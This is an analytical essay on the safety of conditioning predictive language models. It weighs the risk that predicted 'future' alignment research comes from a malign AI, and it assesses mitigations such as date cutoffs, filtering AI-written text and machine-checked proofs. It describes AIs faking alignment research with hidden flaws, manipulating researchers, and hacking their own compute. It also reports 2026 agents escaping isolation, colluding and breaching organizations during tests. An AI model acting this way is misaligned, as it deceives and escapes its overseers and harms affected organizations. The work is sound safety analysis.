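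A predictor can be dangerous without being superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who is trying as hard as possible to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. It would be very unwise to trust the result. They think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

The danger also depends heavily on the predictor's ability. A weak predictor's imitation of a superintelligence can contain only tricks that the predictor can come up with. It might mostly reproduce the villains of science fiction, which would be easy to spot. The danger is greater when the predictor is good at research and the text is hard to check. Writing an alignment method with one well-hidden flaw takes skill, but not superhuman skill, and readers who couldn't find a solution themselves would have trouble finding the flaw. For most of their analysis, Hubinger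 and colleagues assume that it is always fatal to read text that a malign superintelligence is predicted to write. This assumption is useful for planning, but it overstates the danger from a predictor of roughly human ability.

### Whether a malign AI would write for this reader

The value of f is the most disputed part of the argument. To get f close to 1, james.lucassen and evhub had to assume that the AI knows people are running such predictions, wants to influence those people's world, and can work out what they will condition on. An AI that already controls its own world has no obvious reason to spend centuries staging alignment research.

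An AI may have at least two reasons to stage exceptional research. It may suspect that it is in a simulation and want to influence the people running it. Or it may reason that in some worlds nobody ever built it, and that people there will ask a predictor about worlds like its own. If it plants a textbook for them to find through the predictor, they may build an AI to its design. Staging the research would take very little of the resources it controls.

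Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs wouldn't care about fooling the predictor's user, but they say the danger remains as long as some would and the predictor takes this into account. The table shows when this reply works. If one malign AI in a hundred would stage the page, f is 0.01, and the probability of a malign author is 9% at h = 0.0001 and 91% at h = 0.000001. A few such AIs are therefore enough to make a very improbable condition dangerous, but not a moderately improbable one.

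An AI might also fake alignment research for a more ordinary reason: to fool the people around it. Suppose the predictor expects some laboratory in 2030 to use an AI research assistant that is secretly seeking more power. That AI would have a strong reason to write a convincing alignment method with a hidden flaw, because its own developers might adopt it. If a user asked for the best alignment paper of 2030, the predictor could show them the same paper. The AI would have this motive even if it didn't know anyone was predicting it, so f could be substantial without the more exotic motives.

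In a comment on the post, Adam Jermyn suggested a way to make f smaller. If the user picks one of ten possible conditions at random, an AI that has to guess in advance can match the right one at most a tenth of the time. james.lucassen replied with an example in which this doesn't help. Suppose four events can't happen together and each has a natural probability of 1/8. If the user conditions on one of them at random, the AI guesses correctly 1/4 of the time, so the odds of a malign AI rise by a factor of (1/4)/(1/8) = 2. If the user instead conditions on "one of these four events happens", the AI can certainly make that true, but its natural probability is 1/2, so the odds also rise by a factor of 2. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that users should impose the least specific condition that serves their purpose. james.lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomizing,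 since it might still help in more complicated cases.

The comments on Jermyn's post *Conditioning Generative Models* contain an earlier version of this dispute. One reader was nervous about the post's hypothetical world that bans AI research for two thousand years. The reader argued that we assume our own world is safe, but a future that is very unlikely to follow from our present gets more of its probability from other pasts, including one in which a deceptive AI took over a couple of years ago and is now making the world behave strangely so that we will simulate it. The respondent said that the model's expectations come from its training data, and asked why a scheming AI would be a likelier explanation than humans happening to do something odd. In terms of the formula, they disagreed about whether qf is larger than h, and neither estimated either quantity.

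### Safe only where the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Predicting the future is probably safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist then, but if they are likely to exist, they will often have written the predicted pages. The method would then work only when things were going to go well anyway, so it would not reduce the overall risk from AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept this conclusion unless users can find a way to make AI authors less likely.

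The objection is strongest when the user specifies nothing but a date. The predictor then returns a sample of the futures it expects, including the bad ones in proportion to their probability. But a user can also choose a condition, and this changes the calculation. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares carrying out a plan in the real world with predicting a world in which the plan succeeded. Let c be the plan's chance of success, and let n be the probability that a prediction with no conditions would be free of manipulative AI. Carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c. Predicting its success yields a natural world, and so a real solution, with probability:

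nc / (nc + 1 − n)

Suppose n is 0.999 and c is 1%. Carrying out the plan then has a 1% chance of success, while conditioning the model on the plan's success has a 91% chance of returning the real solution. Prediction does better because the condition selects the few histories in which the plan worked, and the user needs only the text from one of them. For a plan with little chance of success, prediction is better whenever n is above about one half.

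This comparison generously assumes that no manipulative AI exists in the real world (if one does, james.lucassen and evhub reason, we have already lost) and that the model always predicts the world the user asked about. Even so, it shows that the objection is too sweeping. The safety of a prediction about the next few years depends on whether the model predicts that a malign AI exists now or will soon. If disaster is twenty years away, predictions of answers written today could still be safe.

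However, part of the objection still holds. If alignment is much harder than people think, c is smaller, because researchers are less likely to solve it, and q is probably larger, because developers who try to build a safe AI are more likely to fail. If c is 0.01% instead of 1% and n stays at 0.999, the chance of getting the real solution falls from 91% to 9%. So the method is most dangerous when alignment is very hard, which is also when people most need it, and the user may not know how hard alignment is.

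### What models infer about authors

Researchers can't yet test whether a model would attribute a superhuman textbook to a malign AI, but they can test whether models recognize AI writing. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI" and had it generate the most probable continuation, a short article about job losses and the misuse of AI. When they added "This article was written by" to the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". They took this to mean that by the end of the article, the model assigned the highest probability to an AI author.

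When Hubinger and colleagues put the same words directly under the heading instead, the model filled in the name Sophia. This suggests it didn't start out expecting an AI author. It may have inferred one from its own prose, or it may have learned that an author's name at the bottom of an article usually belongs to an AI. The evidence is weak for other reasons too. The model was fine-tuned, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI, and when the researchers repeated the test later, they got different text. The article was also bland, so if something in it suggested an AI author, that wasn't exceptional quality.

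Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran a more careful experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a human, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, which was the only distinction Llama 2 could make. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

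The models did worse when they were given only one summary and asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 could still usefully tell authors apart, and it almost never identified a text as its own, even when it had written it. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to identify texts as their own regardless of who had written them. A model's answers about authorship can therefore be a poor measure of its ability to tell authors apart.

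Other researchers got different results with different tests. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study by Davidson and colleagues, who found no consistent self-recognition because the models picked the answer they thought was best. Laine and colleagues found that some models did clearly better than chance and others didn't.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, and had written a tenth of each set. When asked whether they had written each text, the models were right on average 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the long ones, less than the 90% they would have scored by always saying no. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they were right between 10%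 and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

For the long texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40% of the texts. Bai and colleagues concluded from the models' reasoning that the models associated high-quality text with the companies they considered the best. This is a crude form of the chess inference, since the models took a good text as a sign of the author with the strongest reputation. But every author on the list was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good text would make a model guess that an AI wrote it rather than a human. The guesses were also mostly wrong, because the models relied far too much on reputation and too little on the text.

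*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured whether models recognize their own writing without asking them anything. It used entropy, the average log loss a model expects on the next token, which is low when the model is confident about what comes next. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all of the answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with about 70 billion.

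This effect came from fine-tuning. Asvin G. and Lindsey followed OLMo-3 through training and found essentially no difference between its own text and other models' text at the base model stage. The difference appeared after the first round of fine-tuning and grew with later rounds. Similarly, *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports an experiment by Ackerman and colleagues in which a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 recognized its own writing on a range of tasks, but the base model did poorly.

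If a model recognized the earlier pages of a textbook it was writing as an AI's, it would increasingly predict what an AI would write next, even if the prompt described a human author. Current base models don't seem to do this much, which is mildly reassuring because the proposal relies on a model that has only learned to predict. But a much stronger predictor would be better at telling kinds of authors apart, because an author's identity helps to predict the next word. It would only need to notice that the text was more like an AI's than a person's, not that the text was its own.

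### What changed in 2026

Hubinger and colleagues wrote when AI systems had done almost no notable research on their own, so a predictor trained on data from that time had little evidence for attributing good research to an AI. Predictors trained on newer data have much more. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include computer-checkable proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

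These AIs were working for their developers, and nobody has shown that they wrote anything to manipulate readers. The formula therefore also needs a term for harmless AIs that write outstanding work. Take q = 0.001, f = 1 and h = 0.0001 again, and suppose that if there is no malign AI, a harmless AI writes the page with probability 0.0009. The probability that a malign AI wrote the page then falls from 91% to 50%, with 45% for a harmless AI and 5% for a human. As AIs get better at research, a very good page becomes weaker evidence of a malign AI in particular, but the human author the user wanted becomes very unlikely.

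Other events of 2026 are reasons to raise q. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

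A malign AI counts toward q only if it can fake whatever the predictor observes, including news reports and expert reviews, and none of these agents came close to that. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Still, the incidents make it more plausible that an AI could act on a large scale without its developers' knowledge. If a predictor raised q from 0.001 to 0.01 because of them, then with f = 1, the probability that a malign AI wrote a page that humans had a 1% chance of writing would rise from 9% to 50%. Reports of the incidents are also likely to end up in the training data of later models, and a predictor that gives them too much weight would overestimate q even if the real danger were small.

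## Conditions meant to keep AI authors out of the predicted world

Hubinger and colleagues examine several ways to make the model assign less probability to an AI having written the page. A user can add conditions to the prompt, or a developer can change the training data. The main obstacle is a malign AI that already exists, because it could fake evidence that no such AI exists.

### Worlds where AI develops slowly

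A prediction of 2050 is risky partly because a malign AI may appear before then. The user can reduce this risk by conditioning on an event that holds AI back, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, a steep rise in the price of computing, or an AI winter (a period when funding and interest in AI collapse). The event can be undesirable, as long as the model assigns it a fairly high probability and it would slow AI progress a great deal.

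Hubinger and colleagues' most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work. A model conditioned on this war should predict many years of human research, with little risk that somebody builds a powerful AI in the meantime.

In the earlier case, the predictor gives a malign AI a 10% chance of existing by 2050, and humans have a 1% chance of writing the page by then if there is no such AI, so the page has a 92% chance of coming from the AI. Suppose the condition also includes an event that stops any new malign AI from appearing. The predictor still gives a 0.1% chance that a malign AI exists today, and we assume this AI would fake both the news of the event and the page.

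| Probability of the event | Probability that a malign AI wrote the page |
|---|---|
| No event in the prompt | 92% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

Conditioning on an event meant to rule out AI authors helps a great deal if the event is likely, but makes a malign prediction more likely if the event is rare. As the event gets rarer, the chance that it occurs and a human wrote the page falls, while the chance that a malign AI exists today stays at 0.001. If the event has a 10% probability, both chances are about 0.001, so the two explanations are equally likely. If its probability is below about 0.9%, the user would be better off leaving it out.

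This is another reason to keep conditions general. A report that chip production has collapsed is more likely than a report that a war destroyed the factories.

As before, the risk depends on the model's probabilities, not the user's. If a user gives a nuclear war a 10% chance but the model, which has learned more about international politics, gives it 0.1%, the user expects a 50% risk but faces a 99% risk. For conditions about the future, Hubinger and colleagues think users could avoid this mistake by first finding out the model's probability for the event, for example by comparing the probabilities of different headlines. That is much harder for an altered present. The training data already show that there was no nuclear war last year, so the model will give such a war almost no probability.

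The baseline probability is also hard to get from a model. A hidden AI produces no headlines, so no observation in the prompt corresponds to its existence. The user would have to find out what the model represents about the world that does not appear in its output, which is the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

### Predicting the past

Another approach is to lower the baseline probability that a malign AI exists. Developers could train a model only on text written before some year and ask it only about the years between then and now. The baseline would then be the probability the model gives to a malign AI having existed in that earlier year. If that probability is 0.00001 instead of 0.001, a page that humans had one chance in ten thousand of writing has a 9% chance of coming from a malign AI, instead of 91%.

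This approach has major drawbacks because the model can't learn from recent text and can only predict a short stretch of history. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could start collecting very large datasets now and keep training on them long after AI-written text becomes common.

A model that understands what it is has evidence about the present even if all its training text is old, because its existence implies that somebody had the computers and methods to build it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that such a model might predict only histories that end with its own creation.

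### Historical language models

Historians and social scientists have built models of this kind for their own reasons. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth aim to avoid hindsight. A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed, and a language model trained on modern text has the same problem. They therefore trained a family of models called Ranke-4B only on text from before set dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the family was trained on 80 billion tokens and has cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

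Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. They believe it is the largest model of its kind.

Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on school science questions. They also asked the chat-tuned versions about historical events and had another AI judge whether each answer showed correct knowledge beyond what the question gave away.

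| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Easy science questions correct | Events before cutoff recalled | Events after cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 30% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 37% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 56% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, answered 77% of the science questions correctly. Some of the gap comes from the benchmark's modern subject matter and language. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Errors in transcribing old pages also reduce performance. In their experiments, models trained on conventional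 machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

These models are far too weak for the proposal. Levine and colleagues tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program from a few examples in its prompt. Given 100 attempts at each problem, their models solved only those that needed a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In their best example, talkie's prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. They estimate that the corpus of historical English text could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which could not do original alignment research.

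A cutoff of 1930 is also much earlier than the proposal needs, since very little AI-written text existed even in 2015. Finance researchers have trained models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, so that a model's forecasts of share prices can't draw on later events. According to Luo and colleagues, these models have at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on roughly 100 billion tokens per year of cutoff. *Time Machine GPT*, by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, describes an earlier series of this kind. A developer with a much larger budget could presumably train a stronger model with a cutoff in the 2010s, but it would lack everything people have written since, including most alignment research.

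### Later text that gets through

Keeping later text out of the training data has proved difficult. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the larger version can give some details about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that library records dated by the year the series began. Ranke-4B's developers tried to be conservative in dating documents. In an online exchange (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), DGoettlich said that they drop documents with doubtful dates in the source and use the latest date when there are several possibilities.

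*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a failure. Liu wanted a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, but the available collections give no publication dates. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting model could continue a list of emperors' reign names past 1840.

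Liu then had a modern language model classify the books by date, deleted suspicious paragraphs, and trained a new model with 983 million parameters on the remaining 12,262 books. Liu also searched the cleaned collection for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and still found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The four books made up 0.05% of the text.

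Liu also tested the model by measuring how much worse it predicted histories of later events. Relative to a modern model's, its log loss per character was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For general-purpose modern models, the same ratio was about 1. The test shows that the cutoff had an effect, but the increase began before 1840, and none of the tests of the model revealed the later text that Liu had found in the books.

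A few late documents can undermine a date cutoff meant to keep AI authors out. If a collection meant to end in 2015 contains some pages from 2026, a good predictor can infer that the collection ran until 2026, and its baseline probability of a malign AI would reflect the later date.

AI output can also enter the training data while developers process old text. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems transcribe scanned pages more accurately than older software but tend to insert modern facts. They also fine-tuned talkie for conversation using one Claude model as a judge and chats with another, and after this kind of training the 7-billion-parameter version responded in lists. Conditioning a predictor needs only the base model, so developers could skip the fine-tuning.

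### Asking a current model about an altered past

Developers could instead train on all available text and then condition the model on a different past, as Jermyn did with his world that bans AI research in 2000. This keeps the model's abilities and allows very long histories without powerful AI. But the model has been trained on what actually happened. If its training data runs to 2022 and a user conditions it on a nuclear war in 2020, it may treat the war as a hypothetical, or it may infer that the text is fiction or that a deceptive superintelligence has manipulated the record. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach dangerous unless developers understand well which of these inferences the model makes.

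Current models seem to have trouble writing as if from another time. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) told GPT-4o that a passage came from a book published in 1913 and asked it to continue in the same style. A classifier that estimates when a text was written placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text that was less coherent but fitted the period far better.

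The classifier judged only style, and a model could write in a modern style while reasoning correctly about 1913. But when Underwood and colleagues asked models to answer questions as a writer of that time would, up to 20% of the answers, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which is how someone in the present would write about the past. The prompts in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) are meant to prevent this by telling a model that its memory ends on a certain date and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. Such instructions are probably not enough, given the earlier finding that models told to forget an outcome make different forecasts from models that never knew it.

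### Worlds whose AIs are probably aligned

The user doesn't have to exclude every AI if the remaining AIs are likely to be aligned. A user could condition on all the major AI companies having adopted a method the user considers relatively safe. Hubinger and colleagues' examples are imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model, and whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. If the model then predicts that an AI wrote an outstanding page, that AI is more likely to have been trying to help.

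The user needs to know which method to name. If someone already knows how to build an aligned AI, it isn't obvious why they should condition a predictor on one existing instead of building it. Hubinger and colleagues answer that a condition can include things that are hard to achieve in reality, such as companies cooperating closely, sharing much more information about their systems, and testing them far more thoroughly.

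A user could also describe a method only vaguely and condition on news reports that it worked. Whether this helps depends on the probability the model already assigns to the method working. Suppose such reports would appear with a probability of 50% if the method works and 5% if it doesn't, since reporters can be mistaken or deceived. If the model initially gives the method a 30% chance of working, the reports raise this to 81%. If it initially gives the method a 0.1% chance, the reports raise this only to 1%, so in almost all the worlds the prompt selects, the reporters are mistaken or deceived.

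Each addition also makes the whole prompt less probable, which favours the malign AI that may already exist. In the earlier example, the author has a 50% chance of being a malign AI, a 45% chance of being a harmless AI and a 5% chance of being a human. If a condition about safer methods makes the harmless AI ten times as likely to write the page and is itself 50% likely, the probability of a malign author falls to 18%. If the condition is only 10% likely, that probability rises to 52%.

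Hubinger and colleagues think this approach works better as a backstop. A user who is mainly trying to exclude AIs can add that experts generally favour some relatively safe alignment method, in case the model predicts an AI anyway. As a main strategy, the approach requires a very good idea of how to align powerful AIs that have goals of their own, and they said in 2023 that nobody had one. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that developers still don't have a method that works reliably.

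### Removing AI-written text from the training data

Developers could also filter AI-written documents out of the training data while keeping recent text by people, including what they write about AI. The hope is that the model learns that its data collection process records only human writing, and so never predicts an AI author, even for a page from 2050.

The filter would have to be nearly perfect. If AIs wrote 20% of the documents and a filter removed 95% of those without removing any human ones, about one remaining document in 80 would still be by an AI. Training would teach the model that AI-written text sometimes gets through. The AI documents that got through would also be the ones that looked most human to the filter, so the model could learn that its data include AI text that passes as human, which is what a malign AI would want to write.

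Underwood and colleagues' study shows how convincing such text can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on passages from 1905 to 1914, and their classifier could then barely tell its output from real prose of the period. They also showed experts four answers to the same question, one from a real book of the period and three from AI models, and asked them to pick the real one. The experts were right 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Neither the classifier nor the experts were given the task of detecting AI writing as such, and the experts saw only short passages. A filter built for the purpose might do better, but it would also have to handle documents that a person drafted and an AI revised, which neither "human" nor "AI" describes accurately.

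Even with a perfect filter, developers can't be sure what the model would learn from it. The model might conclude that its data never includes AI writing, or only that it never includes writing that looks like an AI's. In the second case, it could still predict a page by a malign AI that writes like a person. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody understands how models generalize from such details of data collection.

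Their most serious objection is that a malign AI could get people to write what it wants. It might persuade a researcher that a flawed method works, and the researcher would then publish a paper on it in their own words. The filter would correctly keep this paper, because a person wrote it, and the model would correctly predict it. Filtering may still help somewhat, since working through people takes more effort and fewer malign AIs might try it. In the formula for the author of an exceptional page, this would lower f, which helps unless the page is extremely improbable.

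### Accepting only machine-checked proofs

The user could accept that a malign author may have written the output and only use it in a form that can't do harm, instead of trying to keep such authors out. For example, the user could require a proof in a formal language. A computer program can then check that every step follows from the rules, whoever wrote the proof.

Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this will work, mainly because people know how to formally verify almost nothing they would want from a powerful AI. Suppose a page contains a proof that a certain training method always produces an honest model. The program can check that the conclusion follows from the page's definitions and assumptions, but not whether "honest" in the proof means what readers think it means or whether real neural networks satisfy the assumptions. A malign author could therefore write a valid proof based on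 a misleading definition or a false assumption.

Formal checking has advanced a great deal in mathematics, where theorems have precise statements, but even there it did not cover all the manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026. Alignment research also includes experiments on real models, judgments about which results matter, and arguments about how future systems will behave, and these have no agreed formal statements to prove.

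Hubinger and colleagues also expect any checking program to have weaknesses that a malign author might exploit, especially if people read the output, since a proof can contain comments and names that the program ignores but a reader doesn't. The user could reduce this risk by writing the theorem, having the model supply only the proof, and looking only at whether the program accepts it. The author could then influence the user only through that result. But the user would need a theorem whose truth would mean an AI is safe, and nobody yet knows how to write one.

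## How much to ask for, and what the answers are worth

Users still have to decide how good an answer to ask for, even after taking steps to make AI authors less likely. Asking for a better answer makes an AI author more likely, and if the model can't write anything that good, the user takes on this extra risk without any benefit. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise asking for exactly as much as the model can deliver, which they call staying on the capability elicitation frontier.

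To find that level, they suggest listing conditions, each less likely than the one before, and measuring the output quality for each. The user stops when the quality stops rising. The numbers below are invented and use a baseline probability of 0.001 for a malign AI that would fake any page.

| Page the user asks for | Chance that humans produce it | Quality of the output | Probability that a malign AI wrote it |
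|---|---|---|---|
| A sound paper | 50% | 40 | 0.2% |
| An unusually good paper | 10% | 60 | 1% |
| A major advance | 1% | 75 | 9% |
| A solution to half the problem | 0.1% | 75 | 50% |
| A full solution | 0.01% | 75 | 91% |

This model can produce text with a quality of at most 75, and asking for a major advance is enough to reach that limit. Asking for a full solution produces text of the same quality with ten times the risk.

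A weakness of the procedure is that the user must read at least one answer from beyond the frontier to learn that quality has stopped rising. In this example, that answer has a 50% chance of coming from a malign AI. Smaller steps would help, since a page that humans had a 0.5% chance of producing has a 17% chance of coming from a malign AI. The user also has to be able to measure quality, and a malign AI's page might score well because it is persuasive.

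Another method is to train a decision transformer, which predicts a score for its output before writing it. The user can then condition on an exact score instead of "as good as possible". But Hubinger and colleagues warn that a careless user could also condition on a score far above any in its training data, which would make this method more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning.

### The max-human level

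However strong the model is, conditioning can't work when the requested output is above a certain level of capability. Hubinger and colleagues call this the max-human level and describe it as what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. Every method of keeping the model from predicting an AI author works by making a human author more likely. If no conceivable group of humans could have written the page, the only possible author is an AI, whatever the prompt contains.

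Conditioning is therefore at best a temporary solution. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform the world will have abilities below the max-human level, and that people can use them to align later models. That can succeed only if people can substantially reduce the danger from AI using work between the typical human level and the max-human level.

Predicting only humans also has a drawback below this level. A model that solves a hard problem by writing out its reasoning works best when it splits the problem into steps that suit its own strengths. A model predicting a human would instead split it the way a human would. The user could describe a human whose strengths match the model's, but such a person would look more like an AI.

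Modest requests may still be valuable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest predicting the work of one real researcher who is in a good mood and has slept well. Researchers do far better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of predicted best days could be very useful. One good day also doesn't suggest that an AI is involved.

### Splitting the problem into many predictions

Asking for a shorter stretch of future research leaves less time for a malign AI to appear in the predicted world, but also less time for the predicted humans to work. If the research divides into parts, the user can make up for the lost working time by running many short predictions in parallel.

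Splitting a request also makes each condition more likely. Suppose alignment consists of two separate subproblems, and humans have a 1% chance of solving each by a certain date. A page that solves both has a probability of 0.01%, so with a baseline of 0.1%, there is only a 9% chance that it is a real solution. If the user asks for the two solutions in separate predictions, each has a 91% chance of being real, and there is an 83% chance that both are.

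This calculation is a case of a more general result by james.lucassen and evhub, who compared several ways of handling a two-part plan. Separate predictions are best when each part is unlikely to succeed. When success is fairly likely, asking for both parts at once can be better, because each new prediction runs the baseline risk again. If each part has a 90% chance of success and the baseline probability is 10%, asking for both together gives an 88% chance of a real answer, while asking separately gives 79%.

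The danger of many predictions depends on whether they go wrong together. If each has an independent probability p of coming from a malign AI, the chance of at least one bad sample in n is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of getting at least one bad sample is about 10% with ten samples and 63% with a hundred. If either all the samples are bad or none are, the chance stays at 1% no matter how many the user takes.

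How the risk adds up over many samples depends on whether the 1% is the user's uncertainty or the model's. If the model is nearly certain whether malign AIs exist, but the user doesn't know what it has concluded, then nearly all the samples come from a world with a malign AI or nearly none do. If the model itself assigns a 1% probability to a malign AI, about one sample in a hundred comes from such a world. james.lucassen and evhub expect a strong model to be less uncertain than its users, so most of the risk would be common to all samples. However, they point out that a malign AI that hides from the internet would leave the model uncertain. The average risk per sample would be the same, but the samples would be less correlated, so a user who ran many would be in more danger.

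Taking a majority vote among similar predictions helps when their risks are independent. If each sample has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two of three are bad is 0.03%. If the samples are always good or bad together, voting changes nothing. Voting is also safe only if a single bad sample does no harm. Hubinger and colleagues worry that one might, for example if the model predicts that a malign AI would try to hack the computers it is running on.

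If users start each prediction from the results of the last, so that the predicted researchers can build on earlier work, they bring back the improbability that splitting was meant to avoid. In the example with two subproblems, pasting the first solution into the prompt for the second raises the probability that the second comes from a malign AI from 9% to 91%, because the model must then account for both solutions. The real figure would be even higher, because a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. After enough rounds, the model may correctly predict that a predictive model produced the earlier work. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous too, since the model may not predict that the other predictor is safe.

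*Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that users can't safely rely on most schemes in which a model answers small questions and then combines its own answers. A user could instead ask the model to predict human research on how to divide up the alignment problem or how to condition predictors. Humans are more likely to make progress on these questions than to solve alignment, so the model is more likely to predict text written by a human than by an AI. But the predicted researchers might conclude that no safe method exists, and an organization that had bet on finding one would have wasted its lead over competitors.

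### When to predict and when to act

Asking for too little is also dangerous. james.lucassen and evhub start from two ways to fail. One can run out of time before somebody else builds a dangerous AI, or cause a disaster while trying to prevent one. Using the model to predict research adds the risk of reading a manipulative AI's output. Hubinger and colleagues call these three risks timeout risk, non-simulation downside risk and simulation risk. Non-simulation downside risk includes the possibility that the predictor itself is deceptive.

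To succeed, a project has to avoid all three. If the risks are independent, its chance of success is the product of the chances of avoiding each one, as in this invented example:

| Use of predictions | Timeout risk | Simulation risk | Other downside risk | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 20% | 32% |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 20% | 43% |
| Heavy | 30% | 50% | 20% | 28% |

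Because the chances multiply, trading a large risk for a small one helps, up to a point. james.lucassen and evhub noted in 2022 that simulation risk was very small because nobody was running such predictions, so people could accept some of it. Running predictions in parallel lowers timeout risk, and conditioning on trusted researchers having approved a paper lowers downside risk, but both raise simulation risk. Removing training text that makes malign AIs seem likely lowers simulation risk but raises the other two, because it weakens the model.

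In one example, people expect to solve alignment in 35 years and expect someone to build artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities, in 25. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 years, so the chance of solving alignment first is about 8%. If predicted research saved ten years, that chance would rise to 50%, or 40% after accounting for a 20% simulation risk.

For a single plan, with c for its chance of success and n for the probability that a prediction with no conditions is free of manipulative AI, the earlier formula favours prediction over action when:

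n > 1 / (2 − c)

The threshold for n is about one half for a plan with little chance of success, two thirds for a plan with an even chance, and 91% for a plan with a 90% chance. People should therefore carry out plans that are likely to succeed and use prediction for those that are unlikely to. Hubinger and colleagues give the same advice when they say that prediction can do much better than hoping for a good outcome if the baseline probability of a malign AI is substantially under 50%.

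Because the user needs only the text, predicting the results of a plan may be useful even if carrying it out would destroy any chance of using the solution, as with the nuclear war in the earlier example. But predicting a plan's success has little real-world benefit if the plan's value lies in passing a law or training a new generation of researchers.

A condition can also be so improbable that imposing it is worse than using the alternative. james.lucassen and evhub set this limit at the odds that a malign AI exists multiplied by the odds that the alternative succeeds. If the odds of a malign AI are 0.001 and the alternative has an even chance of success, the limit is a probability of about 0.001. If the alternative has only a 10% chance, the limit falls to about 0.0001. They warn that going anywhere near the limit would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

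### Telling a right answer from a persuasive one

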